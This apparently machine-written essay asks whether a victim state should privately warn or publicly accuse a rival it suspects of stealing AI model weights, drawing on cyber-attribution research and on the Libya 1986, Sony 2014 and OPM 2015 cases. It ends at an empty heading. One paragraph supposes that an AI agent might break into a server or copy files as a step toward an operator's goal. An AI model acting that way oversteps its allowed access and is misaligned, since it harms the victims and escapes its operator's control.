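# Notifying a Rival State Suspected of Causing an AI Incident

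## Why it is hard to warn the state you suspect

A government that believes another government has stolen an AI model, or used an AI system in an attack, has to decide whether to tell the suspect what it has found. Governments have faced the same decision over bombings, poisonings and computer break-ins. A message may stop the harm, clear up a mistake or discourage a repeat, but it also reveals to the suspect how much the sender can detect.

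Suppose a laboratory in California discovers that one of its internal accounts has been reading the weights of its newest model for several weeks, in pieces small enough not to set off an alarm. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the laboratory's consent. The pieces went to a rented server in a third country. Investigators find a tool on that server that they recognize from earlier break-ins and attribute to a contractor of a rival government. A week later, an intelligence agency passes on an intercepted message in which a ministry official from that government mentions the model by the laboratory's code name.

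The theft is hypothetical, but the interest in model weights is real. In September 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group listed them among "high-value targets for espionage, extortion, and resource theft", according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Researchers who plan for international AI emergencies also expect states to cause some of them. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests its criteria on ten incidents and finds that an AI-assisted espionage campaign by state-sponsored hackers should be escalated.

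In the invented case, the United States is the victim state, where the incident did its harm. Its rival is the suspect state, which the victim believes carried out, ordered or tolerated the incident. The victim can send the suspect a private notice, an official message that it does not make public, or it can make a public accusation, an official statement that names the suspect. Either step depends on how sure the victim is that the suspect was responsible.

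### Three levels of attribution

Attribution is the judgment of who is responsible for an incident, together with the victim's degree of confidence in it. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) distinguishes attribution to a machine, to a person, and to the party ultimately responsible, which is often a state. In its imaginary example, an attack on a Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from a computer in Arkansas whose owner is not involved. A man in Greece has taken over her computer. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian criminal group, whose head is a close friend of an officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. Over dinner, the officer had mentioned to the group's head that a facility in San Francisco was causing him problems.

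Investigators who trace the attack to Karen's computer, and then to the one in Greece, have attributed it to machines, mostly by using technical traces such as network addresses and log files. To attribute it to a person, they must show that George was at the keyboard, since somebody else may have stolen his login. To attribute it to a state, they must decide whether Greece, China or Russia is responsible for what George did. Lin holds that forensic evidence alone cannot decide this, because the answer also depends on motive, law and policy.

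A victim who only wants to stop the damage needs to identify the machine causing it, while prosecutors need to identify the person responsible. A government that wants to deter the next attack needs to identify the state behind it, because a state that loses one hacker can hire another. Warning a suspect state therefore requires a judgment about which state was responsible, and the laboratory's own logs help less with that than with identifying the machine or the person. *Designing escalation criteria* describes a cluster of incidents linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, that was identified through national intelligence analysis, journalism and media audits rather than data from the AI systems involved.

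Investigators can be fairly sure which state was responsible without knowing which people were. Lin's worked example is a 2013 study by the security firm Mandiant, which traced a long espionage campaign to China. Mandiant tied the machines to blocks of internet addresses in Shanghai and profiled several operators, but had little certainty about their real names. It still named Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army with high confidence, because the unit matched the hackers in mission, resources and location. The only alternative it conceded was that another secret, well-funded organisation was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

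Even when an incident is firmly linked to a government, it may be unclear how deeply the government was involved. Lin adapts a scale by the cyber policy scholar Jason Healey, which runs from a state that cannot detect hackers on its territory, to one that forbids hacking but cannot stop it, to one that tolerates, encourages or directs it, and finally to one that does the hacking itself. In September 2026 American agencies accused Chinese firms of copying American models through distillation, or training one AI model on the outputs of another. According to The Straits Times article *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, the agencies wrote that the firms had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness would put China at about the middle of the scale, so a private notice that accused it of ordering the copying on the same evidence would claim too much.

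### Why the suspect may be innocent

In the weight theft, the tool and the server point to the rival's contractor. They would also point there if a third state had staged the break-in as a false flag, an operation designed to blame someone else. The third state would need a copy of the contractor's tool and a server of the kind the contractor tends to rent. Lin considers false clues easy to plant and expects skilled attackers to plant more of them as the stakes grow. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) adds that third parties who want a conflict to continue can undermine an attempt to calm it, and that officials are especially likely to interpret ambiguous information in a biased way when time is short.

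An intercepted message is the best evidence against a false flag, because planting a message inside a ministry is much harder than leaving a tool on a rented server, but it is also the evidence the victim state least wants to show.

A criminal group is another possibility. The contractor's staff may have stolen the weights for a private buyer, and the official who used the code name may have heard about the theft afterwards or may be negotiating to buy the copy. Lin compares this kind of case to a warship firing a missile in peacetime. States answer for their armed forces, so a government that blames a rogue captain has to prove it, for instance by prosecuting him, letting the injured state interview the crew or handing over his orders. Governments have not agreed on a similar rule for hackers. A government that receives a private notice could still offer similar proof, and its willingness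 to do so would be informative.

It is also possible that nobody meant to steal anything. Lin mentioned in 2016 that the perpetrator might be a computer program set to run autonomously. This possibility is more important now that there are AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. An agent might break into a server or copy a file as a step towards some other goal its operator had set. Investigators could then identify the machine and the company that ran the agent without finding a person who intended the theft or a government that knew of it. The victim state would have good reason to tell the government on whose territory the agent was running, since that government could shut the agent down.

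Accusing the wrong party harms the accuser even when no retaliation follows. Nilsson (2025), in *Intelligence and Strategic Communication*, a study for NATO's centre for strategic communications, discusses the recent damage to cables and pipelines in the Baltic Sea. In some cases governments quickly spoke of suspected sabotage by ships with Russian ties, but investigations could not establish any hostile intent. After such cases, audiences give the next accusation less weight.

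### What the suspect learns from a warning

If the suspected state is guilty, it will study the warning for clues to the victim's sources and methods, meaning the people, devices and techniques the victim uses to gather intelligence. If the warning reveals enough for the suspect to find a source and shut it off, the victim has burned that source.

Any warning, however vague, reveals that the victim has detected the operation. The thieves can then wipe the rented server, move the stolen weights and change their tools. The harm to the victim is limited, though. Lin points out that the attacker may not know which of its mistakes exposed it, and that operators who switch to unfamiliar tools may make new mistakes. He also notes that states sometimes leave traces on purpose to show what they can do, in which case a warning only confirms that the victim noticed the traces.

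The date of a warning can help the thieves work out how they were detected. They know when they took each step and can compare those dates with the date of the notice. A notice that comes two days after the first piece of the file left California suggests an alarm in the laboratory's network. If it comes after months of silence, and a week after an official discussed the model with colleagues, the ministry will look for a leak among those colleagues. A warning that is both prompt and confident reveals even more. According to Lin, such attribution is hard because analysts may need weeks or months to combine their sources. A government that manages it in days probably already had a source in place. The victim can delay the warning to obscure how it found out, but the thieves can make more copies of the weights in the meantime.

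The suspected state can use the details in a notice to work out where the information came from. The name of the internal account could have come from the laboratory's logs, and the address of the rented server could have come from the logs or the hosting company, but the ministry's own title for the project could only have come from the ministry. A combination of details can narrow the search further. Suppose thirty officials knew the date of the theft and twenty knew the project's title, but only four knew both. If a notice includes both, the ministry's security officers have only four people to question.

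Technical traces alone rarely support a confident judgment about which state is responsible, so a suspect that knows this will ask what other evidence a confident victim has. Lin's examples of evidence that could justify such confidence are a spy in a senior leader's office and implants in government networks that pick up officials discussing the intrusion. A victim that says it is certain has therefore all but admitted to having access inside the suspect's government. The suspect cannot take the claim entirely at face value, however, because Lin also observes that governments under public pressure sometimes sound surer than their evidence allows.

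The suspect can also learn from what the notice omits. If the thieves used three accounts and the notice mentions one, they may conclude that the other two are safe. Nilsson warns that disclosures can expose blind spots, which an adversary may exploit or use to feed the victim false information. But the victim may know about all three accounts and omit two so that it can keep watching them, and the suspect cannot reliably tell whether an omission is deliberate.

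Companies and governments have found ways to accuse a state while revealing less about how they know. Google warns users when it believes a state has attacked their accounts, but tells them it cannot explain how it knows without helping the attackers. In late 2021, the United States used commercial satellite images to show that Russian forces were massing near Ukraine, so it could keep its classified images secret. A laboratory whose model weights are stolen can similarly use its own logs as evidence, because the thieves already know they left traces there. The logs can prove the theft and identify the machines used, but they will not show what the suspected government knew.

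Intelligence services use a gain-loss assessment to weigh what a disclosure would achieve against the harm it would do to future collection. Nilsson sets two conditions for public disclosure: the intelligence should add something to what is already known, and officials should first remove anything that endangers a source. These conditions conflict because the facts that add the most are often the ones that endanger a source. A private notice keeps the evidence from newspapers and allies, but it does little to ease the problem when the recipient is the suspect, which is best placed to find the leak.

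Losing an intelligence source can itself be dangerous. JD Work's *Burned and Blinded* (2022) examines US countercyber operations, which use offensive means to degrade the tools and infrastructure of hostile hackers. Work draws a parallel with strategic early-warning systems and argues that these operations can be destabilising in a crisis when they succeed. The parallel suggests that a state which follows its rival's intentions through hacked networks relies on them somewhat as it relies on radar. If it loses access to them in a crisis, it may suspect that an attack has begun, or act early because it can no longer see one coming.

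A diplomatic warning is milder than an operation of that kind, so the argument applies only in part. But a warning can still leave each side less able to see what the other is doing. The victim's laboratory closes the accounts the suspect was using to watch it, and the suspect's ministry hunts for the victim's source and shuts it off. If the two states are already close to a clash over something else, each then has to guess more about the other's plans.

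What the ministry finds during its hunt may make matters worse. Access that hackers plant in a network for spying can also be used for a later attack, and *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) calls the two purposes difficult to distinguish. Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) lists this confusion among the ways a nuclear-armed state could wrongly conclude that its deterrent was under attack. How much this matters depends on where the victim's source was hidden. A discovery in a ministry that buys AI models is less likely to cause that mistake than one in a missile command.

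### Four ways to respond

The victim state can say nothing and keep watching. The main reason to do so is to protect its source, which may reveal where the weights went, who is running them and whether the official who used the code name ordered the theft. Meanwhile the thieves keep what they stole and may come back for the next model. Silence also hurts leaders politically when the suspect has benefited from silence before, and Lin thinks leaders in that position will accept more uncertainty to speak sooner.

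The notifying state can ask a question without offering evidence, such as whether the other government knows anything about a break-in at a California company. This reveals little beyond the fact that the break-in was detected, and it gives a government that is innocent, or that has an unruly contractor, room to investigate. But the other government can easily dismiss the question. Based on talks with experts from one major cyber power, Lin suspects that some denials are partly sincere. In Lin's account, technicians correctly tell their leaders that technical evidence from a single incident never proves who did it, and the leaders repeat this publicly.

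A private notice with evidence gives the other government something to act on, such as a server to seize or a contractor to question, and lets it act without publicly backing down. Such a notice could go through the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in 2026. A government needs less confidence to send a notice than to respond forcefully, though Lin expects governments to want more when the suspect is powerful or the relationship covers many issues. The drawback is that sharing the evidence exposes its source.

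A public accusation has the advantage of informing others besides the suspect. Other laboratories can check their networks for the same tool, allies can join in a response, and the suspect's reputation suffers, which may influence its next decision. But the audience will then demand proof and perhaps retaliation, and Nilsson warns that a government finds it harder to compromise after taking a public stand. Lin thinks it highly unlikely that any amount of published evidence would persuade a state to confess when confessing is against its interest.

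A government can start by watching the suspected state, then ask it questions, then show it evidence, and accuse it in public if the answers are poor. Going back to an earlier step is much harder, because once the suspected state has read the evidence, it will be looking for the person or device that supplied it.

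## Accusations based on intercepted messages, Libya 1986 and Sony 2014

The United States was the victim state in both cases. In April 1986 Ronald Reagan publicly revealed what Libyan officials had written to each other about a bombing in West Berlin. Four days later Libya ordered some of its foreign posts to stop using ciphers. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for an attack on the film studio Sony Pictures but withheld its most sensitive evidence, and many security experts did not believe the accusation.

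### What Reagan disclosed

Early on 5 April 1986 a bomb exploded at La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it killed two soldiers and a Turkish woman and wounded 229 other people. On 14 April American aircraft bombed Libya, and Reagan explained the raid on television that evening. In a passage reprinted in Oettinger's *President Ronald Reagan and Libya*, Reagan described three messages: Tripoli's order on 25 March to its embassy in East Berlin to attack Americans, the embassy's message on 4 April that the attack would come the next morning, and its report of success a day later. He called the evidence "direct", "precise" and "irrefutable".

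He did not say how the United States had obtained the messages, but he gave three dates, a sender and a recipient, which were enough for Libya's security officers to look up the cables in their own files. The next morning the Washington Post reported that the Americans had intercepted and decoded them.

Reagan gave so much detail because he was asking others to accept an air raid. In a letter to Congress two days later, published by the Reagan Library (1986), he justified the strikes as self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That argument needed proof that Libya had ordered the bombing or was preparing more, and several allies doubted it. *Target Qaddafi* (Hersh, 1987), based on interviews with more than 70 current and former officials, reports that France refused to let the bombers cross its territory. It also reports that Christian Lochte, who ran the domestic intelligence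 office in Hamburg, said five days after the bombing that there was no hard evidence against Libya, though he could not rule out its involvement.

The US government was partly responsible for this doubt. In January Reagan had claimed "irrefutable" evidence of Gaddafi's role in the attacks on the Rome and Vienna airports the month before. The State Department's published report cited only three passports, used by the attackers in Vienna, that had earlier been lost or confiscated in Libya. In ADST's *Crossing Qaddafi's Line of Death* (2013), an oral history by American diplomats, one of them recalls that they could never say with complete certainty that Gaddafi had ordered the airport attacks, but that they had intercepted the order for the Berlin attack. Because Reagan had already called the weaker evidence "irrefutable", he had to show more in April to be believed.

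Hersh also reports that two days after the bombing, Howard Teicher, a National Security Council aide, proposed that the president make the intercepts public in a speech. One official told Hersh that the aim was to keep a hesitant Reagan from having second thoughts.

Accounts differ on whether the disclosure was convincing. According to Time's *Hitting the Source*, the messages eventually satisfied sceptics such as the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl. Hersh, writing ten months after the raid, cites a senior official in Bonn who said his government remained "very critical and skeptical", even though the Americans had given German intelligence a tape of the intercepts.

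The messages left room for doubt. As officials recalled them to Hersh, the embassy wrote that it had something planned that would make Tripoli happy, and later that "an event occurred". Neither message named the discotheque. Because the White House had asked for the raw translations, the translations bypassed the Libya specialists at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Those specialists had still not seen the messages in February 1987. A State Department official who took part in the deliberations told Hersh that he and his colleagues were satisfied with how the intercepts had been handled.

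A Berlin court later supported the accusation. In 2001 it convicted four people of the bombing and found that Libya's secret service was behind it, though the judges could not establish that Gaddafi had ordered it himself.

### What the disclosure cost

The best public evidence of the damage is in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1999), an internal NSA history that the agency has since partly declassified. Johnson writes that on 18 April Tripoli told a group of posts abroad, which he calls al-Marafiq, to stop cipher communications. This documented loss is narrower than the common claim that Libya changed its ciphers because of Reagan's speech. The speech and the press reports also came within a day of each other, so nobody can tell which of them alarmed Tripoli. Censors removed the passage that follows, and the public record does not show how much Libyan traffic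 the NSA went on reading.

Officials at the time feared far worse, because the leaks followed other disclosures and it seemed that all the NSA's secrets would get out. Johnson reports that the agency's leaders were furious and considered asking for the prosecution of journalists. Some of the harm came from the agency's own reaction. A senior official halted reporting on terrorism until the NSA had a new secrecy system, Spectre, which at first allowed reports to travel only on paper to named readers. This slowed intelligence that might have warned Washington of another Libyan plot. The State Department and the White House staff complained about the delays, and the agency had to loosen its rules.

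Reporting from February 2020 helps explain the NSA's fear. The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television reported that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. According to NPR, the Post's reporter, Greg Miller, had obtained a secret CIA study of the operation. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) says that more than 120 countries bought the company's machines and lists the intercepted Libyan messages about La Belle among the operation's results.

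Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, by two specialists who advised the journalists, explains that Crypto AG sold ciphers that passed customers' own tests but contained weaknesses the NSA could exploit. By 1980 the agency could read 96% of the traffic it intercepted from the electronic machines whose design the Americans and Germans had influenced. A speech that made Libya suspect its cipher machines could therefore have made dozens of other governments suspect theirs.

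Iran became suspicious after La Belle and questioned Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, but it kept using the company's equipment. In 1988 the NSA decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, 80–90% of Iran's total traffic. Iran arrested Bühler in 1992, and the CIA later concluded that Tehran had probably wanted to trade him for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested. After his release Bühler told the press that the machines had back doors. The Crypto Museum considers this affair by far the most damaging in the operation's history. The BND left the operation in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

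The operation survived because a government that learns someone has read its messages still has to work out how. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina summoned Kjell Ove Widman, the company's mathematician, who was secretly working with Western intelligence. He told the Argentines that the Americans had broken their old analogue voice scramblers but that their digital machines were safe, and they kept buying digital machines whose messages the NSA could read. Libya, too, could blame a traitor or a careless clerk before it blamed the machine. Libya still appears on the Crypto Museum's list of customers that the NSA was targeting in the late 1980s, which suggests, but does not prove, that Tripoli never found the real weakness.

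### An earlier warning to East Germany

The Americans had also sent a private notice before the bomb went off. On 27 March 1986 the State Department told East Germany's envoy in Washington that Libyan terrorists were plotting an attack in West Berlin, and demanded that his government rein them in. The NSA's history describes how the East Germans reacted, drawing on files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, that the Americans obtained after the Cold War. The Stasi had known of the plan and condoned it, so East Germany was itself a suspect state.

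The notice did not prevent the bombing, but it convinced the East Germans that the planning group contained an American spy, because they had met the Libyans only the day before receiving it. American officials later said that all the evidence had come from technical intelligence, with no human source. The order Reagan quoted was dated 25 March, so the Americans may well have had their reason for the notice before that meeting. The East Germans' mistake in linking the notice to the meeting helped protect the real source, though it could also have endangered a member of the group wrongly suspected of spying.

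A broader disclosure had more effect on East Germany. The Abu Nidal Organization, a Palestinian group that specialized in international murders, had its headquarters in Warsaw and offices across Western Europe. The NSA worked out its structure from intercepted traffic, and the State Department reluctantly lodged diplomatic protests. Officials then compiled *The Abu Nidal Handbook*, a small book on the group's operations, and the State Department distributed it. Governments agreed to close the group's offices all over Europe, including those in Warsaw and East Berlin. Abu Nidal came to suspect everyone around him of informing, and in 1987 his organization nearly destroyed itself in a wave of executions.

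Johnson credits the handbook with all this, although he was writing for the agency whose reports it drew on. Still, the handbook gave its readers less to trace than the March notice had, because it described a whole organization and did not point to one meeting. A government can also close an office without admitting that it ever approved an attack.

Libya did not give up terrorism. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and American and British prosecutors later charged two Libyan intelligence officers. Reagan had written to Congress that the 1986 strikes were meant to deter such acts, but he bombed Libya and disclosed its messages on the same night, so the effects of the strikes and the disclosure cannot be separated. The Lockerbie case also involved a different kind of evidence. A Scotland Yard investigator found a chip in the wreckage, and the Swiss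 firm that made it acknowledged selling such devices to Libya. Prosecutors could show the chip in court without revealing an intelligence source.

### Why experts doubted the FBI about Sony

On 24 November 2014, hackers who called themselves the Guardians of Peace disabled thousands of computers at Sony Pictures after stealing large amounts of its data. The studio was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, and the hackers threatened cinemas that planned to show it. On 19 December, the FBI announced that the North Korean government was responsible.

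The statement, archived as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, offered three pieces of evidence. The software that wiped Sony's computers resembled earlier North Korean malware in its code, encryption and deletion methods. Internet addresses that the FBI associated with North Korea had communicated with addresses written into that software. The tools also resembled those used against South Korean banks and broadcasters in March 2013. The FBI said it had more evidence but could not share all of it because it had to protect "sensitive sources and methods".

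The evidence may have looked stronger inside the FBI than it did in public. Comparisons with earlier malware persuade only people who already accept that North Korea wrote the earlier malware, and the statement gave no evidence that it had. Marc Rogers, a researcher at the security company Cloudflare, argued that other hackers could have reused the code and that some of the internet addresses belonged to open relays that anybody could use. He also thought the malware showed an insider's knowledge of Sony's network. Taia Global, another security firm, studied the hackers' English and judged that they were more likely to be native Russian speakers than native Korean speakers.

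The security company Norse went further and blamed former employees. Rogers Park Bench (2014), a blog that collected the competing claims, reports that Norse's chief, Sam Glines, told CNN that North Korea was "unequivocally" not responsible for starting or directing the attack. Three days later his colleague Kurt Stammberger told the Daily Beast that disgruntled employees had carried it out in stages, beginning as early as July, and that North Korea had only praised it afterwards.

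The FBI stood by its finding. Dark Reading's *Sony Hacked By N. Korea, Hacktivists, Ex-Employee, Or All Of The Above?* described the rival theories and cited a Reuters report that North Korea had probably hired outside hackers to help. Hired hackers could explain some of the odd details, and North Korea would still be responsible.

The security writer Bruce Schneier said he was deeply sceptical of the accusation, but he allowed that the NSA might have intercepted North Korean discussions of the plan. He added that he could have said the same about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which American intelligence had wrongly believed in before the 2003 invasion. Because he could not see the secret evidence, he judged the accusation by the past record of American intelligence.

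North Korea denied the attack and proposed a joint investigation. The White House refused, and said that North Korea could admit its guilt and compensate Sony if it wanted to help. A joint investigation would have meant showing evidence to the suspect state, but the refusal let Pyongyang present itself as the side that wanted the facts. The United States also asked China to help restrain North Korean hackers, since much of the North's internet traffic passed through Chinese networks.

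On 7 January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, released a little more evidence at a conference in New York. He said that the hackers had usually hidden behind relay servers when they sent threats and posted statements, but had sometimes been "sloppy" and connected directly, exposing addresses used exclusively by North Koreans. This was better evidence than similar code, because North Korea has only about a thousand internet addresses of its own and controls them tightly. It still did not rule out an intruder working through a North Korean computer. Comey said that his critics did not have the facts he had, and that he would keep protecting his other sources.

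Less than two weeks later, The New York Times revealed one of those sources. Citing former officials and a newly disclosed NSA document, it reported that the agency had begun breaking into North Korean networks in 2010, partly through Chinese networks that connected the country to the outside world. Software planted there had let the Americans watch North Korean hackers, and the evidence had helped persuade President Obama that North Korea was responsible. Yet the NSA had not grasped in time how serious the attack on Sony would be. The report explained the FBI's confidence to readers who trusted it, but it also showed North Korea where to look for the intrusion, which the FBI had kept secret despite a month of disbelief.

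### Rebuilding the case from evidence the FBI could show

Private researchers helped settle the argument without using secret intelligence. In February 2016 a group of companies led by the security firm Novetta published the results of Operation Blockbuster, a study that traced the malware used against Sony to a family of hacking tools dating back to at least 2009. The study concluded that an organized and well-resourced group had carried out the attack, which did not fit well with the theory that a few angry employees were responsible. It did not formally blame North Korea's government.

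The Sony investigation is one of the case studies in *Stateless Attribution*, a RAND Corporation report by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017). They found that government accusations often met with suspicion because officials could not share sensitive evidence. They proposed an international organization, without governments as members, that would investigate major cyberattacks and publish its evidence. They accept that it could not resolve some cases, because only a government's intelligence agencies could supply the missing proof.

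The American government made its own public case in a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. Prosecutors filed it under seal in June 2018 and published it that September. In an affidavit of more than 170 pages, an FBI agent set out evidence from about 100 search warrants for some 1,000 email and social media accounts, and from about 85 requests to foreign governments.

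The agent began with the accounts that the hackers had used to send malicious links to people connected with Sony and the film. Internet companies' records of the devices and addresses that had used each account led to other accounts, including several under the name Kim Hyon Woo. The Kim accounts shared devices, contacts and files with accounts that Park had used under his own name while working for Chosun Expo, a company that the FBI described as a front for the North Korean government. The agent also found that the Sony malware shared code with tools used to steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and with WannaCry, the program that locked computers around the world in 2017.

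Each of these links could have an innocent explanation, but anyone who still blamed an insider would have to explain all of them together, and they came from records kept by companies with no part in the dispute. The complaint also named a person and his employer, while the 2014 statement had named only a government. The public case did not rely on what the NSA had seen inside North Korea, although secret intelligence may have told investigators which accounts to search. North Korea replied that Park did not exist. No court has tested the evidence, because the United States has never had him in custody.

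The method took nearly four years, which was acceptable for a prosecution. But a state trying to recover a stolen AI model could not wait that long for the suspect's help.

### What Libya and North Korea learned

Libya learned the dates and contents of particular messages that the Americans had read, and silenced some of its posts as a result. It does not seem to have learned that a CIA-owned company was selling it ciphers. North Korea learned from the FBI that investigators were comparing its code, from Comey that its hackers had exposed their own addresses, and from the press that the NSA was inside its networks. Whether it found and removed the American software is not publicly known, so it is unclear whether the FBI protected the source by withholding details.

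Lost credibility is also easier to recover than a lost intercept. The FBI regained much of its lost credibility by publishing records from email companies, without revealing what the NSA had collected. A government that loses an intercept must find another way to intercept the suspect's messages, and it cannot always tell whether the suspect has stopped communicating or switched to another channel.

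Neither accusation ended the behaviour it condemned. North Korea's hackers went on to rob banks, and the FBI's complaint shows that they were still reusing old code in 2017, more than two years after the FBI had said publicly that reused code helped it identify them.

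## The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi on commercial hacking

The United States seemed, for a while, to have done better with China than with Libya or North Korea. In September 2015 China's president, Xi Jinping, promised in Washington that his government would not hack companies to steal secrets for Chinese businesses, and by the middle of 2016 security researchers were finding far fewer Chinese break-ins. American officials had by then tried public exposure, criminal charges, a private list of suspects and a threat of sanctions. It is hard to tell which of these mattered, or whether the break-ins would have declined anyway.

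### From a company's report to criminal charges

The dispute became public in February 2013, when Mandiant blamed Unit 61398 of the Chinese army for years of theft from companies. The hackers had carelessly logged in to their own Facebook and Twitter accounts through the army's hacking network, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016). Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, called Mandiant's findings "essentially correct", and no official had to disclose what American spies knew about the unit. China's foreign ministry called the accusation irresponsible. Within months Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about American spying. The leaks ended the momentum that Mandiant's report had given Washington, according to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, the security firm that had since bought Mandiant.

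In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of Unit 61398 on 31 counts. These were the first criminal charges the United States had brought against another state's personnel for hacking. Speaking for the FBI in *Combating State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage*, Anderson (2014) said that diplomacy and public exposure had failed to curtail the thefts.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* summarizes the charges, which covered five companies and a steelworkers' union. Prosecutors tied the thefts to business dealings with China. In 2010, while Westinghouse was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state company, one officer allegedly stole its designs for pipes and pipe supports. In 2012, around the time the Commerce Department found that Chinese firms were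 selling solar products in America below fair value, another officer allegedly stole thousands of files from SolarWorld, including correspondence with its lawyers about the trade dispute.

Investigators could have found most of this on the victims' own computers. But the victims' logs would not have supported one allegation, that Unit 61398 had assigned an officer to build a "secret" database of intelligence on the steel industry for a state-owned company. Investigators may have read about the database in an email account they had searched, but the army's security officers had good reason to look for a leak.

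On the day the charges were announced, Tandon (2014) reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* that China had summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues. By accusing China publicly, the United States had therefore lost one of its channels for raising accusations privately. Some in Washington wondered what the charges had achieved, since the accused officers were in China and unlikely to face trial.

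### Silence about the personnel records

In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had broken into two systems at the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the records of federal employees. The breaches exposed the data of more than 22 million people, including fingerprints, health and financial histories, and the names of relatives and friends that applicants for security clearances had listed. Officials said privately that forensic evidence left little doubt that China was responsible. In July the Washington Post reported that the administration had decided not to blame China publicly. The Australian broadcaster SBS reprinted the article as *US avoids blaming China in data theft*.

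Unnamed officials told the Post that they had weighed the gains and losses of attributing the break-in. One did not see "enough benefit in doing the attribution" to outweigh what the United States might lose in intelligence collection. The Post's reporters thought investigators had probably intercepted foreign officials' communications as well as traced the break-in.

The suspicion was hardly secret. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had spoken about China's part in the theft at a public event, saying "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did", according to a report carried by WFDD. The security company CrowdStrike had also traced the theft to hackers affiliated with the Chinese government, using forensic information from the American government. Official silence therefore kept secret how Washington knew, but left Beijing in little doubt that Washington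 suspected it.

Protecting sources was also a convenient reason not to accuse China. The Daily Beast's *Team Obama Knows China Is Behind the OPM Hack* reported that an accusation in early July would have disrupted the final talks on Iran's nuclear programme, in which China took part, and that Xi was due in Washington in September.

Officials considered imposing sanctions without publicly linking them to the theft, then telling China privately that the theft was part of the reason. But the sanctions would then have been hard to justify to everyone else. Reuters' *US unlikely to blame China publicly over OPM data breach* (2015) reported that Susan Collins, a Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, saw deterrent value in showing an adversary that it had been identified. By the end of July the administration had moved partly towards her view. It decided to retaliate, and an official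 quoted by The Washington Times (2015) gave deterrence as one reason to be "a bit more public".

### Why the US treated the two thefts differently

American officials had charged Chinese army officers over stolen pipe designs but kept quiet about the theft of 22 million personal records because they regarded it as ordinary espionage, which the United States also conducts. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, said that he did not blame the Chinese at all and would have taken the same records from China if he could have. Another official worried that if the United States indicted Chinese intelligence officers for this kind of spying, China might indict people from the NSA. Officials treated stealing from companies to help their competitors differently because the American government said that it never did so.

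Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, objected that this let other states spy on a far greater scale than in the Cold War, and at less risk, since no operator in China would go to jail. China also drew the line between commercial and security espionage differently. According to The Strategist, its concept of state security explicitly includes economic security. The Strategist also reports that in 2012 the state oil company CNOOC asked Chinese military intelligence for information on American oil and gas companies to strengthen its position in negotiations.

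A theft of model weights could fall on either side of the American distinction between espionage and commercial theft. If a foreign intelligence service used the stolen model to sort intercepted messages, that would be ordinary espionage. If it gave the weights to a company in its own country, that would be commercial theft, and it could do both. FireEye met the same problem with navigation technology, which has military and commercial uses, and concluded that such thefts were hard to classify without knowing how the data was used. A laboratory that has just discovered the theft of its weights cannot know this, so the victim state would have to either wait for evidence of how the thief was using the model or send a notice that did not depend on the motive.

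### What American officials told China in private

By late summer 2015, the White House was preparing sanctions over commercial theft. In April, Obama had signed an executive order allowing sanctions on people and organizations that stole trade secrets by hacking. Reports that he might use it against Chinese companies appeared at the end of August, less than four weeks before Xi's state visit.

Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's senior official for security and legal affairs, to Washington from 9 to 12 September. According to the official account, The American Presidency Project's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015), Meng met the FBI's director and officials from several agencies, including the Treasury, which administers sanctions. It describes a "frank and open exchange about cyber issues" between Meng and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser.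 The Diplomat (2015) reported that China's foreign ministry emphasized mutual trust and cooperation.

The private message was blunter. American intelligence and law enforcement agencies had drawn up a list of hackers they believed had stolen commercial secrets to sell or pass to Chinese state companies. A person familiar with the matter summed up the message as "We need to know that you're serious," according to *In a first, Chinese hackers are arrested* (Nakashima and Goldman, 2015), the Washington Post article that revealed the list. China quietly arrested a handful of people a week or two before the state visit, so it must have had the names by about the time of Meng's trip.

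A list of names reveals little about how the accuser compiled it, but handing it over is still risky. If the hackers worked for the state, their superiors now knew whom the Americans had identified and could question those men about their mistakes. Nakashima and Goldman could not establish whether the arrested men belonged to the army.

American officials wanted a public trial, which might deter others and would show that the arrests were more than a gesture. But a Chinese prosecutor would need proof that the suspects had carried out the break-ins, and that proof could reveal how the Americans had tracked them. Some officials thought they could share enough evidence safely, as American prosecutors do when they try hackers in open court. Catherine Lotrionte, a former CIA lawyer, agreed, but said that officials would have to be careful about what they agreed to hand over.

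On 16 September, four days after Meng left, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. The two sides had by then outlined a deal in all-night talks. His public threat kept pressure on Beijing until Xi arrived, without naming a hacker or revealing any evidence.

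### What the two presidents agreed

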